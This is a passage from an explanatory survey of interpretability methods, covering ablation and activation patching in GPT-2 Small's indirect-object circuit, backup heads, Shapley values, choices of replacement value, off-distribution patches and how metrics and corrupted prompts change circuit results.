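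Ranking by PIE fixes this but leaves out eight of the nine duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads, because a corrupted prompt with no repeated name gives them nothing to detect. Ranking by NIE places all nine in the top 26.

Groups of heads also interact strongly. Noising only the 26 heads of the circuit lowers the logit difference by 4.75, more than the 3.68 from noising all 144 heads. The contribution of the other 118 heads changes sign depending on whether the circuit is intact. They help when it is intact, and noising them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is noised, they push the model towards the wrong name, so noising them too raises the logit difference by 1.08.

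Vaidyanathan and colleagues then tested the backup name movers by comparing each one's NIE before and after noising the three name movers. If a head is a backup, its NIE should grow. The NIE changed by less than 0.02 for heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10, three of the four backups that most resemble name movers, and rose by 0.10 for the fourth, 10.6. The largest changes were in heads that Wang and colleagues had thought least like name movers. The NIE of head 10.2, which copies both names, rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and that of head 11.2, which favours "John" in the intact model, rose from −0.36 to 0.24.

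This may well be compatible with the strong joint effect that Gong and colleagues found, despite the apparent conflict. The changes for all eight backups sum to about 1.06, and heads 10.2 and 11.2 supply four-fifths of that. The group can therefore compensate a good deal even though several of its members barely respond. Gong and colleagues also showed that the backups' response matters. After zeroing the name movers, they held the eight backups at the outputs they had in the intact model, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. The comparison is only rough, because they replaced activations with zeros instead of corrupted values.

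The meaning of xINT's sign depends on whether the heads are helpful or harmful. Every pairing of an S-inhibition head with a negative name mover has a positive xINT, which means that the negative name mover does less harm once the S-inhibition head is removed. Without head 8.6, for example, the NIE of head 10.7 shrinks from −1.25 to −0.62. For two helpful heads, a positive xINT would instead suggest that each can compensate for the other's removal.

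Measuring interactions can also correct an existing account of a circuit. Earlier researchers had described the first MLP blocks in the year task as a chain in which most blocks rely on the ones before. In a pure chain, every xINT would be negative, because ablating an early block already deprives the later ones of their input. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating MLP 1 reduced performance by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 reduced it by 0.517, while ablating both reduced it by 1.107. The positive xINT of 0.216 suggests that the two blocks partly do the same job, which had gone unnoticed because nobody had ablated them together.

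### Sharing out the credit

Another approach gives each component a single score that takes all the combinations into account. The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. Let v(S) be the network's performance when only the components in the set S are intact. The Shapley value of component i, in a network of n components, is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

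where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. In other words, start with everything ablated and restore the components one by one in a random order. The Shapley value is the average improvement at the moment when i returns. The values of all the components add up to the difference between the intact network and the fully ablated one, and a component that never makes a difference gets zero.

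In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) used Shapley values to test how far single lesions can mislead. They evolved a small network to play the arcade game Space Invaders. It scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play and about 1,650 for a person. They lesioned every node and every connection, first singly and then in many combinations. They sampled 1,000 random orders because the full set was too large.

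Lesioning the connection from node 0 to itself did more damage than lesioning any other single connection. Yet silencing node 0 altogether, which removes that connection and ten others, did almost no harm. Node 0 stands for the action "do nothing". One input node excites it, and its connection to itself inhibits it. Removing only the self-inhibition therefore lets node 0 win out over the other actions, and the player freezes while the aliens shoot. Play recovers if a second lesion also removes the exciting input.

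Single lesions suggested that the exciting input hardly mattered, but its Shapley value was strongly negative because it does harm in every combination where the self-inhibition is missing. The Shapley values also ranked node 0 first among the nodes. Fakhar and Hilgetag attribute this ranking to the node's self-inhibition, but that seems incomplete, since silencing the node also removes the excitation that makes the inhibition necessary. They found the mechanism by recording the nodes' activity, and they say that Shapley values show how much an element contributes, not what it computes.

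The two gates show how much the score leaves out. For a network with two components, the formula reduces to

φ₁ = ½ [v(1 alone) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(both) − v(2 alone)].

In the OR gate this is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½, and in the AND gate it is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½. Every input of either gate gets one half, although only the OR gate still works after losing an input. The first bracket is the component's PIE and the second is its NIE, so the Shapley value here is their average, and averaging removes the difference between the gates. The silent backup in the preemption network also gets one half, although it contributed nothing to the answer.

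Scores for pairs of components can separate OR from AND, but they can fail when three components interact. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, consider three random bits and an output that is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. No one can predict the output better than chance without knowing all three bits. Some standard pair scores are therefore zero for every pair, while others spread the three-way effect over the pairs and suggest two-way interactions that don't exist.

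To fix this, they report both the most that each pair of components cooperates and the most that it duplicates work, across all states of the other components. They ran all 1,024 subsets of ten IOI heads with mean ablation. Induction head 5.5 and the S-inhibition heads cooperated (0.383 on average) and hardly overlapped (0.003), which fits the negative xINT between these groups. Pairs of name movers scored 0.272 for cooperation and 0.165 for overlap, so much of each would have cancelled out in a single signed number.

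Duplicate-token head 3.0 and induction head 5.5 only overlapped, which fits poorly with Chen and colleagues' finding that induction heads need input from duplicate-token heads. These numbers also probably overstate the typical interaction, because taking the maximum over 256 states of the other eight heads favours extreme values.

### Searching for a backup after a removal

Gong and colleagues proved that the usual measurements on an intact model cannot detect some backups. Suppose the output is q + (1 − q)b, where q is 1 while the main route works and 0 once it is gone, and b is the backup's activation, also 1. While q is 1, changing b does not affect the output, so the backup's gradient and ablation effect are both zero. An irrelevant component with an activation of 1 would also have zero gradient and zero ablation effect, so any score computed from these three values is the same for both.

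They measure each head's ablation effect twice, once with the name movers intact and once with them removed, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. For the 141 other heads, this takes 283 runs per prompt. A documented backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% when heads were ranked by ordinary single ablations. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the 94% fell to about 40%, so the result depends on which heads are missing and not just on how badly the model is disrupted.

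Some of this success was to be expected, because Wang and colleagues had found the backups by removing the same name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore drew up another list of likely backups without removing anything, and the method did even better on it, though the list had only five heads. The proof also doesn't rule out using other kinds of evidence. Ranking heads by how strongly they attend to "Mary" reached 96% without ablation, but this requires already knowing what the backup is supposed to do. Growth was a much weaker guide on other mechanisms. It correlated positively with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

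Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, deleted a whole circuit and ran the search again. Their task contrasts prompts such as "The bridge was inspected by the", which calls for a person, with "The bridge was flooded by the", which calls for a thing or an event. In GPT-2 Small and three newer models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, they looked for the smallest set of connections that restored at least 85% of the difference between the two prompts. After they deleted that set, the best circuit they could find among the remaining connections restored less than 0.05%. When they deleted only the 20 highest-ranked connections, the best new circuit restored between 1.6% and 5.6%.

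The result for the 20 connections was almost inevitable given an earlier experiment in the same study. Ablating those connections had left the whole remaining model with only 1.4% to 5.6% of the difference, so a part of that model was unlikely to do much better. The ablation is also better evidence against a backup, because every remaining component could respond to it.

Punzo and colleagues accept that a backup might appear only with a different measure or different sentences, or might be spread over too many connections for their search to find. It might also have been inside the circuit they deleted, since they selected circuits by denoising, which picks up both inputs of an OR gate. Most of the circuits were also large, containing 7% to 13% of the model's connections.

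A backup could also go undetected if it shares an input with the main route. One of the highest-scoring connections runs from the input to the first MLP block, and much of the later computation depends on that block. Cutting that connection could disable the main route and the backup together. To find such a backup, a researcher would have to cut the main route after the two separate.

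## What to put in place of a removed activation

Every ablation puts some value in place of the activation it removes, and the replacement has effects of its own.

Zero is an arbitrary value for the model, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out. A zeroed component resembles a missing one because it adds nothing to the residual stream, but there is no reason to expect zero to be its resting state. If a head's output along some direction varies between 8 and 10, the later layers have always received at least 8. Zeroing the head removes that constant contribution as well as the variation that distinguishes one input from another, and the resulting change can be many times larger than that variation. Li and Janson describe an exception in networks trained with dropout, which learn to treat zero as an absence of information. Zero ablation is cleaner in these networks, but dropout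 also encourages redundancy, which makes them harder to decompose.

Zeroing removes a component's output, whereas patching changes it by the difference between its values on two prompts. The two methods can therefore give different results even in a network that only adds its components' outputs. Suppose the sign of the total decides the answer, and two components each contribute 1 on the prompt under study, for a total of 2, and −2 on another prompt. Zeroing either component leaves 1, so the answer stays the same. Patching either one with its value from the other prompt gives 1 − 2 = −1, so the answer flips. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs cases of this kind and notes that they look like self-repair, although no component has compensated for the ablation.

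Mean ablation keeps a component's constant contribution and removes the variation. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant to use if everything after the component is linear and the loss is squared distance. But transformers are not linear, and the mean may be a value that no input produces. For example, a component that outputs +1 for "true" and −1 for "false" equally often has a mean of 0, which the later layers may never have received. Means can also leak information. Researchers often compute a separate mean for each token position, so the mean at the last position of the longest prompt comes from that prompt alone and identifies it. Li and Janson pool the later positions to avoid this.

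Some of the damage from mean ablation may have little to do with what the component computed. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, mean-ablated the blocks of several image classifiers one at a time. As a control, they changed each block's output by the same amount but shuffled the change among its entries. In MambaVision-T, the real ablations reduced accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled ones reduced it by practically the same amount (the 90% interval for the difference ran from −0.044 to +0.016 points). In DeiT-Small, the real ablations reduced accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled ones. The contrast is partly due to MambaVision's robustness, since ablating one of its blocks does so little damage that there is little difference to detect. Even so, a drop in accuracy can evidently reflect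 how far an ablation moves the residual stream, and at which layer, more than what information it deletes.

A resampled activation is a real output of the component. *Causal scrubbing*, a method for testing explanations of a network, uses resampling partly on the grounds that zeros and means push the model off its usual distribution in an unprincipled way. But a resampled activation also carries information about another input. Li and Janson imagine a classifier that depends entirely on one component to tell two inputs apart. If that information were removed, a sensible model would give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of log 2 (about 0.69). If the component instead carries the other input's activation, the model gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the loss is infinite.

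Nor does a natural value for one component guarantee a natural state for the network. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give an extreme example. Let the output be

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄,

and suppose that h₁ and h₂ are equal on every input, so that they always cancel. One input gives (1, 1, 1, 1) and y = 1, while another gives (3, 3, −1, −1) and y = −1. Copying only h₂ from the latter into the former gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and y = −1. The patch reproduces the other input's output exactly, although h₂ has no net effect on the output in normal operation. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation unlikely in real models.

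| Replacement | What it removes | What it can bring in |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The component's usual level and its variation between inputs | A value far outside the usual range |
| Mean | The variation between inputs | A blend that no input produces |
| Activation from a random input | Information about the current input | Another input's content, which may conflict with the rest |
| Activation from a matched prompt | Only what differs between the two prompts | The matched prompt's content on that point |
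| Optimal constant | The variation between inputs | A value fitted to the task, which may activate idle parts |

The choice of replacement can greatly affect a circuit's score when researchers replace everything outside the circuit. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes circuits for completing the documentation of a Python function, found by replacing the excluded connections with activations from a corrupted prompt. When the excluded connections carried mean activations instead, the circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. So a circuit that works with one replacement may depend on something the excluded part of the model still supplies.

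### The constant that does least harm

Li and Janson ask how well the model could have done on a task without the component. They require the replacement to be independent of the input, and call this total ablation. Zeros, means and randomly resampled activations meet this requirement, but an activation from a matched prompt does not, because that prompt shares most of its words with the original. They measure a component's importance by the loss gap, Δ, which is how far the altered model's predictions are from the original ones on average. Optimal ablation replaces the activation with the constant a* that minimizes Δ. There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

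No total ablation can have a smaller Δ than replacing the activation with the optimal constant. Resampling, for example, amounts to drawing a constant at random, and the average loss over many draws cannot be lower than the loss from the optimal constant. Li and Janson argue that every total ablation deletes all the information the component carried about the input, so if one does more harm than the optimal constant, the excess must be spoofing.

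They tested this on indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, ablating each of the 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks in turn:

| | Zero | Mean | Resample | Matched prompt | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss gap | 0.0584 | 0.0405 | 0.0559 | 0.0296 | 0.0035 |
| Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 88.9% | 100% |
| Rank correlation with matched prompt | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 1 | 0.907 |

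By this reasoning, spoofing accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component and two-thirds of the damage from mean ablation. For the median component, Li and Janson's method gives nearly the same gap as matched prompts, which they consider the best of the older methods, and they also find this agreement reassuring. But it doesn't extend to the average gap, which is more than eight times larger with matched prompts, so the two methods must disagree strongly about a minority of components with large effects.

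Optimal ablation can overstate or understate a component's importance. If every possible output of the component conveys something specific about the input, no constant is uninformative, and some spoofing remains, which makes the component look more important than it is. The fitted constant may also make it look less important, because, as Li and Janson acknowledge, it may activate mechanisms the model was not using for the task. They think this unlikely for complex tasks, because idle mechanisms would waste capacity. That argument is not very reassuring for GPT-2 Small, where removing the name movers and their backups together did far more damage than expected from removing them separately.

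Optimal ablation also, by design, assigns zero importance to a component that adds the same vector on every prompt of the task, because the optimal constant can be that vector. This result is correct as a measure of what the component conveys about the input, but wrong for deciding whether the model needs the component at all.

Li and Janson searched for circuits, meaning small sets of connections that still performed the task. At 1,000 connections, the loss when the excluded parts were set to optimal constants was 32% lower than with activations from matched prompts, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with resampled activations. The circuit that Wang and colleagues had assembled by hand also came closer to the search results under optimal ablation. The best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower, whereas with each of the other replacements, the search found smaller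 circuits with losses 84 to 85% lower. Li and Janson count this in favour of their method, which is reasonable only if the hand-built circuit is roughly right.

Which constant is "optimal" depends on what it is fitted to minimise. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, fits its constants to minimise the error in predicting the text. Such a constant can make the ablated model better than the intact one, for instance by correcting a mistake that the intact model makes. Li and Janson instead minimise the distance from the original model's predictions, partly to rule out such improvements, because they want to explain the model's behaviour, including its mistakes.

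### How patches leave the natural range

An off-distribution activation is an internal state that the network does not reach on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues show that patching can produce such states even when both of the activations it combines are natural. Suppose the natural activations fill a ball of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) lie on its edge. A patch that takes the first coordinate from one and the second from the other produces (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

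√(r² + r²) = r√2,

about 41% beyond the edge. This is also the worst case for a ball, because each part contributes at most r² to the squared distance. More generally, Grant and colleagues prove that mixing coordinates is safe only if each coordinate can take any of its natural values whatever the others are. Among convex shapes, only a box aligned with the coordinates has this property, and activations that correlate with one another do not fill such a box.

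Grant and colleagues then measured the effect of three methods in language models built on Llama. Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations of two classes. The sparse autoencoder method replaces an activation with one rebuilt from the autoencoder's features. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns which directions hold a variable and swaps the activation along those directions only. They compared the altered activations with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the points in one set must move to match another set. They subtracted the distance between two natural sets to exclude ordinary sampling variation. All three methods produced activations that differed from natural ones by more than this baseline, and plots of the two main directions of variation showed visibly separate clouds. The distances can't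 be compared across methods because the layers and models differed, and distance alone does not show whether an experiment reached a wrong conclusion.

### A patch that works by the wrong route

Grant and colleagues built a small network to show how a wrong conclusion could arise. It has four inputs and three hidden units:

- u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

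The score is u₁ + u₂ + u₃, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural activations. Their average is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for A and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for B. The patch adds the difference, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each B activation.

| State | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | u₁, u₂, u₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
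| B, case 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, patched | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, patched | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of A | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The patch changes the class from B to A in both cases, so a researcher who recorded only the class would count two successes. But in case 1 the whole score comes from u₃, which is inactive in all four natural activations. Grant and colleagues call such a unit a hidden pathway, meaning a part that is inactive on natural inputs but becomes active and affects behaviour under an intervention.

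Case 2 flips through u₁, a unit that natural A inputs do activate, but the patch activates it in an unusual way. The unit receives 0.375 from h₁, 0.125 from h₂ and 0.25 from h₄, and its threshold is 0.5. Without the contribution from h₄, which is positive only for class B, the unit would stay at 0, so the patch succeeds partly because it leaves some of B's signal in place.

Grant and colleagues suggest checking the diagnosis by moving the patched activation to the nearest blend of natural A activations. The flip then disappears, which they take as confirmation that it came from leaving the natural range. But both patched activations move to the average of the two A activations, which is the only blend of them that scores 0. Any patch that landed there would therefore fail the check, whichever units it had used. The same row of the table also shows a problem with using means as replacements,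 since the network does not assign the average A activation to class A.

### When leaving the range does no harm

Many departures from the natural range don't affect the output. The next layer's weights may cancel the change, or the change may only make a negative number more negative before a ReLU turns it into 0. An unnatural combination of values can also be harmless. Suppose that b is about 1 when a is low and about 5 when a is high, and that later layers use only the sign of b. A high a with a b of 1 never occurs naturally, but b is still positive, so the output doesn't change.

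A change can also seem harmless because the researcher has tested too few situations. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. They extend the small network with a third class, C, and a context signal v. For the patched case 1 activation, A and B tie at 0.25 (the network breaks ties in favour of A), and C scores v − 0.5. The network therefore answers A when v is below 0.75 and C when v is above it. On the four natural activations, C scores only v − 1 and cannot win until v exceeds 1.25. An experimenter who tested only low values of v would see the patch succeed and miss that it had lowered the value of v at which the network answers C.

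To reduce these risks, Grant and colleagues add a penalty when training DAS. For each intervention, they collect natural activations that have the variable values the patch is supposed to produce, average them into a target t, and penalise the patched activation p by

½ × (distance between p and t)² − ½ × (cosine of the angle between them).

In a Llama-based model, giving this penalty a small weight reduced the divergence without reducing accuracy (the share of patches after which the model gave the expected answer). On an artificial task with ten classes, a version of the penalty restricted to the relevant directions lowered the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. Directions learned this way also transferred better to classes outside their training set. Across 30 training runs, the divergence explained 73% of the variance in transfer accuracy.

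Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty discourages both harmless and harmful divergence. The penalty also uses an average as its target, and their own ReLU network would not classify the average of the two A activations as A.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether distance from natural activations can identify the harmful cases. They planted hidden pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they didn't change the models' answers. After an intervention, Liu and Chen switched the pathways off to check whether its success had depended on them. In a task where the model chooses "he" or "she", two of the measures did worse than chance in every model: the distance to the nearest natural activation, and the distance to a flat surface fitted through neighbouring ones. Patches that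 succeeded through a planted pathway were usually closer to natural activations, by these measures, than patches that succeeded through the model's own mechanism. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small change to the activations alter the decision, whereas genuine successes often need a larger one.

A third measure, Mahalanobis distance, accounts for how widely natural activations vary in each direction. On the same task it did better than chance in GPT-2 Small and in most of the tests on two Pythia models, but not in Qwen2.5-7B, so it is unreliable as a warning. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for analysing models that score other models' answers, uses it to flag patched activations that lie far from the natural ones, and labels them "pernicious" if they also change the score by at least a tenth of the original difference. That rule would label any effective patch outside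 the natural range pernicious, whichever pathway it used.

Liu and Chen had more success with a test on later layers. They limited each neuron in those layers to its range in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. The test distinguished planted successes from genuine ones well, except when every neuron stayed within its own range and only the combination of values was unusual.

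In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on neurons outside their natural range. This is encouraging, but it covers only hidden pathways that push individual neurons out of range. When Liu and Chen applied the same criterion to planted pathways, it detected 80 to 94% of the cases where single neurons left their range, but at most 2.6% of those where only the combination of activations was unnatural. Patches that researchers optimise for success are riskier than standard ones, because the optimisation can find dormant directions.

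### Must an intervention stay within natural states?

Those who would restrict interventions to natural states argue that a mechanistic claim is about the computation used by the unmodified model, as *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) puts it. A pathway that never operates in the unmodified model cannot be part of that computation, however reliably an experimenter can activate it. In the ReLU network, for example, someone who inferred from the patched case 1 that the network recognises class A through u₃ would be wrong about every natural input. Copying h₁ from A's case 1 into B's case 1 would have been a natural intervention, since it reproduces A's activation exactly, and it flips the class through u₁.

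But this restriction would rule out half of the experiment, because the same copy made into B's case 2 gives (1, 0, 1, 1), which no input produces. In the four natural activations h₃ is always 1, so a researcher who saw only those could not learn what the network does with h₃, or tell this network from one without u₃. Li and Janson raise a similar difficulty for real models. The value of one neuron can usually almost be recovered from the others in its layer, so changing it alone nearly always creates a combination that no input produces. A strict ban on such combinations would therefore allow very few interventions on single components.

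The opposing view is that an unnatural state serves as a stress test, like loading a beam far beyond ordinary use to learn its properties. A network computes a definite output for every activation, whether or not an input has produced it yet, and "natural" is relative to the inputs someone has collected. If the ReLU network later received (1, 1, 1, 0), an input with both of A's features, its score would be 2, and u₃ would supply half of it. The supposedly misleading patch had already exposed u₃, but only to a researcher who recorded the hidden units, since the flipped class alone doesn't show which units produced it. A stress test also doesn't show which components the network uses on ordinary inputs, which is the usual question in an ablation study.

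Grant and colleagues hold that the answer depends on the claim being made. In a talk on the paper, they distinguish finding "a" pathway that does something from finding "the" pathway that does it. In both cases of the ReLU network, it is true that adding this vector turns B into A, and that the network contains a route by which the vector can produce A. The claim that the patch works by the route that natural A inputs use is false in case 1 and only partly true in case 2. Liu and Chen make the same distinction. They say a wrong route may not matter to someone who claims only that a direction is sufficient to control the model.

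One objection is that this makes the standard too easy to adjust, since a researcher whose patch turns out to be unnatural can make a weaker claim instead. Grant and colleagues accept that no list of harmless divergences holds for all claims. Even a change that cancels out completely is harmless only at one level of description. If two inputs with weights 1 and −1 both rise by 1, their weighted sum stays the same but each product changes, so the change matters to a claim about either weight. *Position* (2026), a paper on unstated assumptions in interpretability, recommends that researchers state such premises, including the premise that patching has not activated a dormant parallel circuit.

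The claim-dependent view seems the most defensible, because each of the other two is right about a different kind of claim. It does not loosen the standard for ablation much, because a claim like "This head moves the name" is about what the model normally does. An experiment in an unnatural state supports that claim only if there is some evidence, such as a recording of the later units, that the altered model still computed its output in the usual way.

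## How the choice of prompts, metric and task changes patching results

The replacement value is one of several settings that can change the result of a patching experiment. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compares seven earlier studies on six settings, including the replacement value, the token positions and whether the researchers ablated a circuit or everything outside it. No two studies used the same combination. Researchers also have to choose the prompts, the score and how to average it.

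### The corrupted prompt

There are other ways to corrupt an IOI sentence besides swapping the names or using unrelated ones. Heimersheim and Nanda list several corruptions and what each one reveals. The table adapts their list to "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary" and her name comes first.

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What differs from the clean prompt |
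|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | The right answer and its position |
| John and Mary … Mary | The right answer, but not its position |
| John and Mary … John | The position of the right answer, but not the answer itself |
| Alice and Bob … Bob | Which names appear, but not their pattern |
| Mary and John … Alice | Whether a name occurs twice |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All of these |

The choice of corrupted prompt affects which heads a researcher finds. In GPT-2 Small, induction head 5.5 stands out with unrelated names but not with swapped ones. Zhang and Nanda denoised one head at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average over all heads. When they changed only the second "John" to "Mary", they detected one of the three name movers. When they gave the two people in the opening clause random names, almost every variant of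 the method detected all three. They suggest that the one-word change traces which of the two names is the answer, or its position, while new names in fixed positions show where the model processes the names themselves. The detection rule may also contribute to the difference, because a few very strong heads raise the standard deviation, and a head with a sizeable effect can then miss the cut-off.

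### Noise instead of another prompt

Some researchers add Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the key words instead of writing a corrupted prompt. Meng and colleagues used this method in 2022 on prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and concluded that language models recall facts mainly in the early-middle MLP layers, while processing the last token of the subject.

Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment in GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of factual prompts. They corrupted the subject either with noise or by replacing it with a similar one, such as "The Colosseum", and restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak hardly stood out with a replaced subject. When they varied the number of restored layers, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, replacement gave the sharper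 result.

On IOI, Zhang and Nanda applied both methods to the second "John". Scored by the probability of the right name, the two methods detected different heads:

| Group | Name replaced | Noise added |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Duplicate-token | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| S-inhibition | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Negative name movers | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Induction | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

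All the detected heads belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues found, so the problem here is that some heads were missed. Noise also made one head, 0.10, look harmful, although it normally helps by marking the repeated name.

There is some evidence that noise disrupts the circuit as well as removing information from it. In clean runs, the name movers gave 0.58 of their attention to the right name. After a replacement, they attended in the same way, but with the roles of the two names exchanged. After noise, they gave 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the clean values of the S-inhibition heads brought back the whole logit difference after a replacement (1.04, where 1 is full restoration), but only about half after noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacement where possible, though they do not dismiss the noise results as illusions. Heimersheim and Nanda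 also warn that the model can still give the right answer with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used.

### The metric

A model turns its logits into probabilities with the formula

probability of a token = e^(its logit) ÷ sum of e^(logit) over all tokens.

Because of the exponential, the same change in a logit can have very different effects on the probability. The figures below are invented. They describe a model with only three possible answers, "Mary", "John" and "the", of which "Mary" is correct.

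| Effect of the patch | Logits before (Mary, John, the) | Probability of Mary | Log probability of Mary | Logit difference | Top answer right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary +2 | 0, 5, 3 | +3.6 points | +1.96 | +2 | No, before and after |
| Mary +2 | 4, 5, 3 | +46.1 points | +1.06 | +2 | Only after |
| Mary +2 | 10, 5, 3 | +0.7 points | +0.01 | +2 | Yes, before and after |
| Mary −2 | 0, 5, 3 | −0.5 points | −1.99 | −2 | No, before and after |
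| Mary +2 and John +2 | 4, 3, 5 | +33.1 points | +0.86 | 0 | Only after |

In the top three rows, a component makes the same contribution to the residual stream and gets the same logit difference score. Measured by probability, it looks decisive in one case and negligible in another, depending on what the other components have already contributed. Log probability works well while the answer is unlikely, but hardly changes once the answer is nearly certain. Accuracy changes only when the patch moves "Mary" into first place.

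In the bottom row, the patch makes names in general more likely. Probability, log probability and accuracy rise, which suggests progress on the task, but the logit difference does not change. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a researcher may want either result, depending on whether the question includes how the model decides to produce a name.

Measuring probability can miss a component that works against the answer, as in the row with "Mary −2", because a probability already close to zero cannot fall much further. Zhang and Nanda observed this with negative name mover 11.10. After they replaced the second "John", the model gave the original answer an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. The head's effect was −0.022, short of the detection cut-off of −0.027. With three unrelated names, the starting probability was only 0.0005, and probability detected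 neither negative head, while the logit difference detected both.

The metric can change where in the text the model seems to process a fact. Zhang and Nanda compared the total effect of patching MLP layers at the last token of the subject with the effect at its middle tokens. When they corrupted the subject with noise, the last token had 1.74 times the effect of the middle ones measured by probability, but only 0.77 times measured by logit difference. Those results support the claim that recall happens mainly at the last token only if the metric is probability. When they replaced the subject with a different one instead, the last token had the larger effect on both metrics, 4.33 times by probability and 1.22 times by logit difference.

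Logit difference can also mislead, because it rises when the logit for "Mary" goes up or when the logit for "John" goes down. In a corrupted run, "John" usually has a much higher logit than "Mary", so a patch that damages the model can look like a success. Suppose the logit difference is 5 in the clean run and −5 in the corrupted run, and a patch makes every logit equal. The difference is then 0, which counts as restoring half of the behaviour, although the model now gives every word the same probability. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately. They also suggest computing several metrics, since this takes little extra work, and trusting the logit difference most when the metrics give different results.

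The choice of wrong answers matters too. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) studied how models of 2 to 9 billion parameters count letters, with prompts such as "The number of p's in apple is". They subtracted the average logit of the two most likely wrong answers from the logit of the right one, and patched only prompts on which this score was positive. A model can have a positive score and still answer wrongly. If the right count has a logit of 5 and the wrong ones have 6 and 2, the score is 5 − 4 = 1, even though a wrong answer has the highest logit. Including such prompts makes sense in a study of why models miscount, but readers could easily assume that the model answered them correctly.

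### Units and averages

Researchers can ablate a whole component, which changes what every later component receives from it, or a single connection, which changes what only one of them receives. Miller and colleagues tested the IOI circuit both ways. Wang and colleagues' score of 87% came from ablating whole heads and keeping each circuit head only at the token positions where it was meant to act. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did. They find this worrying because a test on connections at specific positions best matches the circuit as Wang and colleagues described it.

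One possible reason is that the test on connections removes more of the influences that work against the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a circuit can seem to recover all of a behaviour if it includes half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones, so a score near 100% may come from two errors that cancel. To avoid this, some researchers use KL divergence, which compares the full output distributions and penalises deviations in either direction. However, it is also affected by changes unrelated to the task.

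Other small changes also affected the score. Scores were lower with resampled activations than with mean activations, and lower when the excluded heads' connections were ablated at every token position. In sentences where John gives the drink, scores were higher when the sentence began "John and Mary" than when it began "Mary and John". Scores also rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the mean activations.

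Even the order of the arithmetic changed the score. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts, then took the circuit's average as a percentage of the whole model's. Taking a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave much higher scores. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Averaging first gives 1.75 ÷ 2.05, or 85%. Taking the percentages first gives 75% and 500%, which average 288%. Miller and colleagues found individual prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matches the model on average, but not on many individual prompts.

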